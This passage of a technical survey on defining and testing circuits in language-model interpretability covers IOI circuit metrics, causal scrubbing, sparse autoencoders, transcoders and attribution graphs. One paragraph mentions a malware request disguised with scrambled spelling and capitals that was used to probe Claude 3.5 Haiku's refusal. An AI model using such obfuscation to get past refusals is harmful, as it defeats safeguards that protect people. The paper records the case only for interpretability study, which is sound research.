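All three circuits are perfectly faithful. The first is incomplete, because ablating A destroys the circuit's performance but does not harm the model's. The second is complete and minimal. Ablating A alone changes nothing, but ablating A after B lowers the score from 3 to 0. This is why the minimality criterion lets the researcher ablate other nodes first. The third circuit is not minimal, because D makes no difference whichever other nodes are ablated first.

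### How the circuit scored

The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, or about 87 per cent of the model's value. For comparison, the researchers built a naive circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers and the weaker duplicate-token and induction heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, so it would rank above the fuller circuit if faithfulness were the only criterion.

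The completeness test partly distinguished the full circuit from the naive one. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to try, so Wang and colleagues ablated random subsets and then each group of heads in turn. The full circuit performed close to the model in all these tests, while the naive one performed well below it.

They then searched directly for bad cases, adding nodes to K one at a time to widen the gap. The full circuit failed this test, with the worst subset producing a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. The naive circuit did about equally badly. One subset from the search consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and such mixtures did not indicate what was missing. Because the criterion covers every subset, the circuit is incomplete by the paper's own definition, and the encouraging results for random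 subsets show only that failures are uncommon.

The documented circuit does not fully match the model even under the ablation that revealed the backup heads. Gong and colleagues compared how much the model and the circuit each lose when the name movers are ablated. The two losses differed by 0.47 for a circuit without backups and by 0.30 for the documented circuit. When they replaced the documented backups with eight heads chosen by their own method, the difference fell to 0.24.

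On minimality, every head changed the score by at least 1 per cent of the model's logit difference in some setting. This is a low bar, and some heads barely cleared it:

| Head | Ablated beforehand | Score before | Score after ablating the head too |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition head 7.9 | The other three S-inhibition heads | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Name mover 9.9 | None | 2.62 | 2.26 |
| Name mover 9.6 | The other two name movers | 1.91 | 2.11 |
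| Backup name mover 11.9 | Name movers, negative heads and the other backups | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Ablating head 9.6, a name mover, improved the score, but the head still passes because the criterion counts only the size of the change. The second row gives the intact circuit a score of 2.62, while the faithfulness result implies 3.10. If 2.62 were right, the circuit would reach only 74 per cent of the model's score.

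In the same tests, the circuit scores 4.07 without the negative heads, more than the whole model. These heads belong in the circuit because the aim is to explain what the model does, including what makes it do worse.

### What changed from 2021

Elhage and colleagues had read their circuits from the weights, whereas Wang and colleagues found theirs by changing activations and measuring the effect over a set of prompts. Wang and colleagues used the weights to check individual heads, as in the copying test, but not to decide which heads belonged in the circuit.

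As a result, a circuit is now relative to three choices: a behaviour, a dataset that elicits it and a metric that scores it. Conmy and colleagues, who adopted the subgraph definition, describe these choices as the first step of a common workflow, before the choice of graph and the search for the circuit. (Their program later rediscovered nine of the 26 heads automatically.)

The IOI circuit has no single faithfulness score, because the score depends on the set-up used to measure it. Conmy and colleagues redrew the circuit with separate edges for queries, keys and values, which gave it 1,041 of the graph's roughly 32,000 edges. They tested it on 50 prompts from a single template, patching in activations from individual reference sentences instead of averages. The model's logit difference was 4.11 and the circuit's was 3.24, or 79 per cent of the model's, compared with 87 per cent in the original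 set-up.

The dependence on the dataset also limits what the circuit explains. Wang and colleagues used their account to design prompts that should confuse the model. They inserted a short sentence that repeats the right answer, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two parts of the usual prompt. Both names now occur twice, so detecting repeats no longer distinguishes "John" from "Mary". The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence does not by itself explain the errors.

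The successful prediction supports the account, though Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without it. The simple rule would have discarded both names, but the model still chose correctly in about three quarters of the cases. Some other mechanism must be contributing, and a circuit defined on prompts with one repeated name does not have to include that mechanism.

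IOI has since become the most widely used task for finding circuits, according to *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The description of a few heads with one job each fits larger models less well. Even in GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads acting directly on the output did not attend to either name. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how three models with 3 to 4 billion weights learn invented labels from examples in the prompt. They also found groups of heads with distinct roles, including a group that writes against the most recently seen label, much as the negative name movers write against "Mary". But a single role can involve about 90 heads. In another group of about 20 heads, ablating six named heads did no more damage than ablating six random heads from the same layers. When so many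 heads share a role, it is difficult to say which of them a minimal circuit should contain.

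## The definitions in use, compared

Most researchers would agree that a circuit is a small part of a network that does something identifiable, but they differ on what kind of part it is and what it has to do. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) surveys over 300 works on interpretability, focusing on the inner structure of networks. It introduces circuits as individual subnetworks, which can be as small as "just a few neurons and weights". A figure caption adds that people can understand a circuit as performing a specific task. The survey doesn't formally define a circuit or list other researchers' definitions.

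Räuker and colleagues group studies of circuits by method, and each method implies a different definition of "circuit". In weight masking, researchers train a mask that removes as many weights as possible while the network keeps its performance on some of the data, and the circuit is what remains. Data-based methods look for inputs that activate a neuron, and feature synthesis creates such inputs. In both, a circuit is a set of neurons with recognisable meanings. In ablation studies, a circuit is the set of parts whose removal changes a behaviour.

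These methods can pick out different parts of the same network. Suppose two neurons in an image classifier both detect dogs, and either one is enough for the right answer. Looking for inputs that excite each neuron would reveal both, while a mask would keep only one. Ablating one neuron at a time would reveal neither, because the other would still be working.

Räuker and colleagues also complained that many successes of circuit analysis had come from toy models and had taken intensive work by human experts. They expected practical uses to require automation. They wanted researchers to try their methods on randomly chosen subtasks, not only on circuits that happened to be easy to interpret. When Conmy and colleagues introduced their search program, they cited the survey on how much manual inspection circuit analysis took. Automation also required more explicit definitions, because a program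 can't use an expert's intuition about what a circuit is.

### From sets of weights to causal models

*NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023) defines a circuit by what it does, regardless of which parts it consists of. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) defines it as a set of weights. Most other recent definitions start from the computational graph, including those in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a circuit most abstractly, as a causal model that need not consist of the network's own parts.

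| Source | In its own words | Unit | What makes it a circuit | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Räuker and colleagues | "just a few neurons and weights" | Neurons and weights | People can understand it as performing a task | How to test this |
| Lepori and colleagues | "a portion of a model that performs some high-level functions" | Weights or neurons | It performs a high-level function | Which functions are high-level |
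| *Towards Interpreting Language Models* | "sparse subsets of neural network weights" | Weights | It is responsible for some of the model's behaviour | How the weights work together |
| Conmy and colleagues | "subgraphs with distinct functionality" | Nodes and edges of a chosen graph | It captures most of a behaviour | What each part does |
| Rai and colleagues | "meaningful computational pathways" | Features or components | It makes a specific behaviour possible | Which pathways are too general to count |
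| *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* | "components hypothesized to drive the model's behavior" | Whatever the user chooses | Someone proposes that it drives a behaviour | How much evidence this needs |
| *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* | "a sparse subgraph" | Units such as MLP neurons or features | It underlies behaviour on a task or dataset | How sparse it must be |
| *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* | "a causal graph" | Variables | Its output equals the model's on the task | Whether the model computes it that way |
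| Barez and colleagues | "components and interactions that jointly contribute" | Components or features | It contributes to a computation or behaviour | How large the contribution must be |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph responsible for a given behaviour, which is close to the usual wording today. Definitions also change when one paper cites another. *NeuroFaith* (2025) cites Räuker's survey as saying that circuits are "sparse oriented subgraphs with interpretable functional roles", but the survey's section on circuits gives a much looser definition that requires neither directed edges nor a role for each part.

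### Circuits and subnetworks

Lepori and colleagues distinguish subnetworks from circuits, two terms that others often treat as synonyms. In their usage, a subnetwork is any subset of a model's weights or neurons, and it is a circuit only if it performs a high-level function. A random half of a model's weights is therefore a subnetwork but almost certainly not a circuit.

Their software looks for subnetworks that are circuits. It freezes the model's weights and trains a mask with one entry for each weight or neuron, usually with a penalty for every entry that stays on. The mask ablates the weights or neurons whose entries are off. In one demonstration, they trained a two-layer transformer to add and multiply, then trained one mask for each operation. The two subnetworks overlapped almost completely in the first layer's MLP but very little in the second layer's MLP and two of its heads. Each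 subnetwork is a circuit by their definition, because addition and multiplication are high-level functions. The weights the two share are also a subnetwork, but the overlap alone does not show that these weights perform any function of their own.

*Towards Interpreting Language Models* defines circuits in terms of weights. To support the idea that a few weights are often responsible for much of a model's behaviour, it cites "winning lottery tickets", sparse subnetworks that perform nearly as well as the full network. But such a subnetwork does almost everything the network does, so it is weak support for the definition. Its existence shows that networks have many weights to spare, but is little evidence of whether one particular behaviour depends on a small subset of them.

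### Three ways to be too permissive

Rai and colleagues describe how the term "circuit", which had already moved from features to components, widened again. Some researchers now apply it to the general flow of information through a language model. The survey counts all such work as the study of circuits, provided that the goal is to find pathways connecting components or features. This criterion makes sense for deciding what to include in a survey, but it is too loose as a definition because it depends on what the researchers were looking for rather than on a property of the subgraph they found.

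Barez and colleagues give a narrower, textbook definition. They define a mechanism as the organisation of activations, or of the transformations applied to them, that produces a behaviour. A circuit is a subgraph that can describe a mechanism, with components or features as its nodes. However, its parts need only contribute jointly to the behaviour, a condition the whole model also meets. They require a circuit to be small only when they describe research on a model's capabilities, which looks for minimal sets of components sufficient to reproduce a capability. Their examples include both the induction circuit and QK circuits, so both meanings from 2021 are still in use.

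*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* replaces "contribute" with an exact condition. Let h be the model and S the inputs of a task. A circuit with m components is a graph of m real-valued variables that takes its input from S, with a path from the input to an output variable v for which

v(S) = h(S).

If "output" means the model's logits, this condition is strict enough to exclude the IOI circuit, whose logit difference is lower than the model's. But it also admits graphs that explain nothing. With m = 1, a single variable can apply the entire function h to the input and so match the model perfectly. The paper notes that a trivial circuit like this exists for every model and every number of components. The definition therefore also needs to tie the graph to parts of the model, as the subgraph definition does.

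### Whether a circuit includes its explanation

Researchers also disagree about whether a subgraph is a circuit before anyone can say what its parts do. Conmy and colleagues write that a researcher who has isolated a subgraph has found a circuit, and can then propose and test functions for its nodes. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses "circuit discovery" for the search for the subgraph and "mechanistic interpretability" for the explanation of its parts. Rai and colleagues likewise separate the question of which components are responsible for a behaviour from how they produce it.

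Other definitions include at least part of the explanation. *NeuroFaith* makes "functional roles" part of the circuit itself, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines circuits as subgraphs that "implement specific algorithmic functions". This is closer to the original idea of Olah and colleagues, who required a circuit's weights to make sense to a person who knew the features. Lepori and colleagues take a middle position, requiring a function, such as addition, of the circuit as a whole but not of its parts.

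Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a good reason for wanting an explanation. Researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because they can read off every weight and activation, but they do not understand the principles behind its behaviour. Isolating a subgraph reduces the number of low-level facts but does not reveal those principles. For example, a reader could not tell from a list of the 1,041 edges in Conmy's version of the IOI circuit that the model detects a repeated name.

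Keeping the explanation separate from the circuit also lets researchers correct an explanation without claiming to have found a different circuit. *Copy Suppression*, for example, added to the account of the negative name movers, but these heads remained part of the IOI circuit. Separation also lets a program score a subgraph without knowing what its nodes do. And some uses might not need an explanation that people understand. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that software might compare why a trusted model and an untrusted one act alike, using only the structure of the two explanations.

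On balance, it is more practical to call the subgraph the circuit and treat the explanation as a further claim about it. The drawback is that finding a circuit then shows less than it may seem to. Wang and colleagues' criteria of faithfulness, completeness and minimality all apply to the subgraph. A circuit could meet all three even if every description of its heads were wrong, so the descriptions need separate tests.

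### Testing an explanation

Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing both test explanations of how a model works. In each, the researcher draws the explanation as a small graph and matches its nodes to parts of the model. Redwood Research writes this as a triple (G, I, c), where G is the model's graph, I is the explanation's graph and c maps each node of I to its own node of G. If two nodes of I share an edge, the matching nodes of G must share one too. Every explanation therefore consists of a subgraph of the model and a claim about what its nodes represent.

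Redwood Research uses the example of a model that receives three numbers and checks whether the first or the second is greater than 3. Suppose that three of its parts, A, B and C, each receive all three numbers and send a signal to a fourth part, D. A sends 1 if the first number is greater than 3 and 0 otherwise. B does the same for the second number. C sends a signal based on the third number, but D ignores that signal. D answers "yes" if it receives a 1 from A or B.

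The circuit consists of A, B and D, and it is perfectly faithful because ablating C changes nothing. In the correct explanation of the circuit, A checks the first number and B checks the second. Another explanation swaps these roles. Both explanations give the right answer for every input and involve the same three nodes, so neither the model's normal answers nor ablating C can show which is correct.

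Causal abstraction uses interchange interventions. The researcher runs the model on one input, called the base, but sets one part of the model to the value it has on another input, called the source. The researcher then makes the same change in the explanation and compares the two answers. Here the base is (2, 1, 7), for which the normal answer is "no".

| Part changed | Source | Model's answer | Correct explanation | Swapped explanation |
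|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 0, 4) | yes | yes | no |
| A | (5, 6, 7) | yes | yes | yes |
| B | (8, 0, 4) | no | no | yes |
| B | (5, 6, 7) | yes | yes | yes |

In the first row, the source's first number is 8, so A sends 1 and the model answers "yes". Under the swapped explanation, A depends on the 0, so the answer should stay "no". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions for which an explanation correctly predicts the model's answer. In this small sample, it is 100 per cent for the correct explanation and 50 per cent for the swapped one.

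Geiger and colleagues applied the test to a network they had built by hand. It receives two pairs of shapes and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, and 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources, one for each comparison. The network's output matched the algorithm's every time. The weights of a network trained on the task did not show whether it used this algorithm. The researchers could still match this network to the algorithm after rotating its activations into a new coordinate system, so the algorithm's variables corresponded to directions and not to individual neurons.

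The test can only assess explanations that someone has proposed. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers have to work out which matches between algorithm and network to test, and may miss a real structure by testing the wrong ones.

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by making only changes that should leave the model's performance intact if the explanation is right. Working backwards from the output, it replaces the value of each part in the explanation with that part's value on another input, chosen at random from those on which the part should represent the same thing. It replaces everything that is unimportant according to the explanation with values from random inputs. It makes all these changes in the same run.

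For the input (5, 1, 7), the right answer is "yes". Under the correct explanation, A detects a number greater than 3, so its value may come from (8, 0, 4), where A also sends 1. The answer remains "yes". Under the swapped explanation, A reads the 1, so its value may come from (2, 0, 4), where the second number is also small, and A now sends 0. B supposedly reads the 5, so its value may come from (8, 0, 4), where B still sends 0. D then receives no 1 and outputs "no". The explanation scores lower the more often this happens.

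The method tests which inputs an explanation groups together, which is a weaker claim than the explanation itself. The explanation that A checks whether the first number is 3 or less would also pass, because it divides the inputs in the same way. The swapped explanation would pass too if, in every input in the dataset, the first two numbers were either both greater than 3 or both not.

### How well explanations have scored

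Redwood Research first tried causal scrubbing on a small transformer that classifies sequences of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The basic explanation was that two heads check whether the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening as closing ones, and a third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. Two further claims specified how these heads get their information. Scores ran from 0 per cent for random labels to 100 per cent for the model's normal performance. Adding one of the two claims to the basic explanation gave 88 or 84 per cent, depending on the claim, and adding both gave 72 per cent. More detailed explanations permit more replacements, so they have more opportunities to fail.

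The simple two-head account of induction did much worse at first. It recovered only 35 per cent of the model's performance when Redwood Research tested it in a two-layer model without MLPs, on web text where induction was likely to help. The score rose to 86 per cent after the researchers let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one and added other routes through the first layer. Some of the missing pieces were edges, so the result is evidence against the two-head subgraph as well as its explanation.

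A high score can also be misleading. Redwood Research gives the example of the negative name movers, which reduce the model's performance by working against the right answer. An explanation that ignores them may therefore seem to account for all of that performance.

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later wrote that he thought nobody had produced very faithful explanations of models beyond toy ones, and that he did not expect anyone to. Another researcher replied that explanations of small models trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well under causal scrubbing, which is encouraging but does not contradict him, since those are toy models. A third commenter asked whether unexplained sparse circuits might still be useful, and was told that this would probably depend on the architecture and on how sparse the circuits had to be. If Shlegeris is right, a definition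 requiring a very faithful explanation would rule out every circuit so far found in a full-size language model.

The two positions differ partly in degree. Geiger and colleagues treat ablation tests of circuits as a special case of causal abstraction in which the explanation has only three variables. On this view, even a bare subgraph comes with a very rough explanation, which is that only the parts inside it matter for the behaviour.

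### Choices that every definition involves

A definition has to specify the circuit's units, which are often attention heads and MLPs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses much smaller units, the rows and columns of weight matrices, in models trained so that most of their weights are zero. In *NeuroFaith*, a circuit is a set of points that each combine a token position with a layer, and the researcher chooses separately how finely to divide the computation at each point.

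Definitions with the same nodes can still differ in their edges. Barez and colleagues allow an edge to represent either a flow of information or a transformation. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) looks for routes by which attention carries information. A circuit defined only as a set of weights has no separate edges.

A circuit's output is undefined until researchers choose how to ablate the rest of the model. A subgraph that still performs the task when the rest is ablated to zero is called a sheaf.

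Most definitions require a "sparse" or "minimal" subgraph without giving a number. The circuits in *Represented Is Not Computed* kept 28 per cent of the possible connections between sources and targets, while Conmy's program kept about 0.2 per cent of GPT-2's edges for the task of predicting a later year. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* warns that the result can depend heavily on the performance metric and the cut-off. It partly avoids this problem by scoring every edge instead of classifying it as inside or outside the circuit.

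Whether a subgraph counts as a circuit depends on the chosen inputs, which may be a whole dataset or a single prompt. A subgraph that matches the model on one set of prompts may not match it on a larger set.

Few definitions rule out a second circuit for the same behaviour, although researchers often speak of "the" circuit. *Represented Is Not Computed* states that its search does not prove that a circuit is unique or minimal. Across three separately trained models, 17 of the 18 connections found in any model were found in all three. This is good evidence that the search finds the same kind of circuit each time, but each model could still contain another subgraph that performs the task equally well.

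## What the nodes and edges stand for

A transformer's design already separates attention heads from MLPs, which makes them the easiest nodes to use. But they can be hard to interpret because the same head or MLP often serves several purposes. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) found evidence of this in a two-layer model without MLPs. One of the model's heads continued repeated sequences, as an induction head should, but it also seemed to raise the probability of words from earlier in the text even when the words before them did not match.

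A circuit that includes this head includes both behaviours, and ablating the head removes both. An explanation that mentions only repeated sequences would fit some datasets and fail on others. A whole MLP is even harder to explain because the node stands for thousands of neurons. Researchers have therefore looked for smaller nodes. Some use single MLP neurons, while others train a second network to find features in the model's activations and use those features as nodes.

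### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation of the model as a sum of features:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x).

Here x is the activation, vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. The error ε(x) is the part of x that the SAE does not reproduce. Training penalises both the error and the total activity of the features, so only a few features are active on any one input.

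There are usually many more features than entries in x. In an invented example with b = 0, x has two entries and three features point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could approximate the activation (3.2, 0.8) as 2.5 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8), with an error of (0.1, 0). The feature along (0, 1) is inactive even though the second entry of x is not zero. According to Barez and colleagues, by mid-2024 researchers could extract features this way from models with billions of weights.

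The two sides of the equation are equal, so replacing x with the sum does not change the model's output. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) therefore treated the feature activations and the errors as nodes of the model itself. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, with 64 features for each entry of the activation. The errors accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations.

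With so many nodes, patching each one separately would take too long. Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients instead. If a feature has activation a on the present prompt and a′ on a contrasting one, the effect of patching it on the metric m is roughly

(∂m/∂a)(a′ − a).

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all nodes at once. The estimate was poor in the earliest layers, so they averaged the gradient over ten points between a and a′. They then kept the nodes with the largest estimated effects.

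They tested the method on sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject, such as "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does". They scored each circuit on a scale where 0 is the performance of the model with every node set to its average value and 1 is the performance of the full model. Circuits with fewer than 100 features as nodes scored above 0.5, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to reach 0.5. Human raters also found the features easier to interpret than the neurons.

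The comparison favours the features somewhat, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. An error node is a whole vector and can carry much more information than a neuron. When they removed the errors in the residual stream, performance dropped sharply. One circuit they labelled by hand had 86 nodes but scored only 0.21. It still suggested a readable algorithm, in which some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and others carry this information past the end of the relative clause.

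Feature nodes have also helped researchers change a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. Ablating the features that a person judged irrelevant to profession raised the classifier's accuracy on balanced data from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent. This is good evidence that the labels on those features were roughly right, since the person had only the labels to judge by.

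### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations before and after an MLP, but not how the MLP turns one into the other. Patching can measure how a feature before the MLP affects a feature after it, but only on a particular input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates some later feature on one prompt. We can't tell from this result whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

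They replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a wider network that receives the MLP's input and learns to reproduce its output from a few active features. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(x),

where T(x) is the transcoder's output, zᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i, and λ sets the penalty for active features. Each feature has an encoder vector e, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector d, which it adds to the residual stream when active. The direct contribution of feature i to a feature j in a later layer, at the same token position, is

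zᵢ(dᵢ · eⱼ).

For example, if dᵢ is (1, 2) and eⱼ is (0.1, 0.2), their dot product is 0.5. When feature i has an activation of 4, it contributes 2 to feature j. Only the activation changes with the input, so researchers can calculate the dot product once from the weights. They can calculate the connection between each token in the vocabulary and a feature in the same way. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the tokens with the strongest connections included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature detects Polish surnames.

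To test whether transcoders make features harder to understand, Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. With samples this small, the result shows only that the two kinds of feature are about equally interpretable.

### Drawing an attribution graph

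In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a related tool to trace how a model produces one particular token. They call the result an attribution graph. They studied an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

They first train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the output of the MLP in that layer and in every later one. If aₖ is the list of feature activations in layer k, the reconstructed output of the MLP in layer l is

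ŷₗ = Σₖ≤ₗ Dₖ→ₗ aₖ,

where Dₖ→ₗ holds the decoder vectors from layer k to layer l. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku. Models often strengthen the same information in layer after layer, and a cross-layer transcoder can represent all of this with one feature. This shortened the average route from the prompt to the output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

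A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the MLPs. For the research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The test set excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text. There is still a large gap between the two models because small errors in early layers grow in later ones.

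For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model that corrects these errors. At every layer and token position, they add the difference between the MLP's true output and the reconstruction. They also freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors of layer normalisation at their values from the original run. The local replacement model then produces exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The outputs match by construction, so this isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

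The graph has nodes for the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the errors and the most likely output tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t has the value

Aₛ→ₜ = aₛwₛ→ₜ,

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛ→ₜ is the weight between the two features. The weight adds up all routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, but not through other features. Each feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. If a feature receives 2 from another feature, 1.5 from a token and −0.5 from an error node, its total input is 3. The only nonlinear step left is the feature's own threshold, below which it stays inactive.

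Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. The researchers take the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix N. Multiplying the edges along a path gives the strength of that path, and

N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

adds up the strengths of all paths between every pair of nodes. They keep the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the total influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

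The researchers acknowledge that the cut-offs are arbitrary. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes, which accounted for 70 per cent of the most important inputs in the graph. A setting that kept 236 nodes raised this to 87 per cent.

Given another acronym prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the research model continues with "DAG". The graph for this prompt has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the right place, and these in turn promote "DAG". To make the graph readable, the researchers grouped similar features by hand. For example, they merged three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter matters here.

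### What the graph leaves out

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one stops there. This may matter little on ordinary prompts, but it mattered when researchers gave Haiku a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

Freezing the attention patterns hides why a head attends where it does. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph links the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It does not show that the head attended to that token because "Aunt" came before it, which is the main point of the induction circuit. In Elhage and colleagues' terms, the graph includes the OV circuits but omits the QK circuits. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graphs are "essentially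 useless" in many such cases.

There are ways to fill this gap. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had already broken down attention scores in GPT-2 into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to. In a text that repeats "WebM", an induction head at the second "Web" attended to the first "M". The pairs that contributed most combined a "Web" feature at the second "Web" with a feature at "M" that represents "the previous token is Web". This is the induction circuit with features as nodes. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to attribution graphs.

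The graph also omits inactive features, although the fact that a feature is inactive can help explain the model's output. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know what kept the "unable to answer" features inactive. Ameisen and colleagues can add inactive features to a graph, but only if they already suspect which ones are relevant.

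### Checking the replacement against the original

The most serious objection is that an attribution graph describes the replacement model, which could reach the same output as the original model by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues raise this objection themselves. When they traced "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with a separate transcoder for each layer, features for Copenhagen and Denmark activated one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder moved the Copenhagen features into layer 1, so its graph did not show this interaction. If the interaction happens in the original model, the simpler graph is misleading.

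They therefore tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured how later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence predicted by the graph was 0.72. They also disturbed the original model and the local replacement in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over the following layers.

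They also suppressed groups of features to see whether the output changed as the graph implied. Given "36+59=", Haiku normally answers 95. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given an answer ending in 2, as 6 + 6 does, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted that the last digit would change while the rest of the sum stayed roughly right, but not what the new digit would be.

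Some of these tests were less demanding than they appear. The researchers kept the attention patterns fixed in the original model too, so the tests could not reveal errors caused by freezing them. A direct edge is also almost certain to pass, because it comes from the same weights that determine the effect of the intervention, so only indirect effects, such as the effect of A on C through B, are a real test. The researchers also often had to reverse a feature's activation instead of just removing it, and then reported the range of layers with the strongest effect. Overall, attribution graphs are a good source of hypotheses about the main steps of a computation, but weaker evidence for long chains of individual features.

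Other researchers can now run such checks on open models with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library. It draws attribution graphs for models that already have transcoders and lets users set features to any value. Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

### Single neurons as nodes

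Neurons are part of the original model, so using them as nodes doesn't require replacing any part of it or introduce the errors that a replacement would. The usual objection is that circuits made of neurons are too large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* disputes this, partly on the grounds that earlier comparisons used the wrong values as neuron activations.

An MLP applies its nonlinear function between two matrix multiplications. Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any single entry of an activation vector, including entries of an MLP's output. The newer study instead used the outputs of the nonlinear function, before the second multiplication. This makes a large difference because the second matrix can spread the effect of one active neuron over every entry of the MLP's output, so a mechanism that uses a single neuron could appear to involve hundreds of output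 entries.

The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, using the same four agreement tasks as Marks and colleagues. For each task, they used 300 pairs of prompts to choose the nodes and 40 others to test the circuit. During the test, they replaced the nodes outside the circuit with their average values. Using the intermediate numbers as nodes made the circuits about 100 times smaller than using the MLP outputs.

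The neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Another way of estimating each neuron's effect eliminated this difference in size. It multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by a gradient, as before, but calculates the gradient in a version of the model with its nonlinear steps held fixed, which takes one backward pass instead of ten. The researchers used this modified version only to choose the neurons and tested the resulting circuits in the original model. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's ability to do the task.

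These circuits contain no attention heads, so the test leaves the heads running. The result shows that the task depends on few MLP neurons, but not that it depends on a small part of the whole model. The edges were also much less sparse than the nodes. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80 per cent of the model's performance.

Anthropic's researchers had used attribution graphs to study how Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. To see whether neurons could support the same kind of explanation as learned features, a later study traced how a version of Llama answers the same question. The search returned 257 neurons. Using descriptions written by another language model, the researchers picked out 23 with especially clear meanings and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing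 the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing a group's activations altered the model's first choice for every group except "state".

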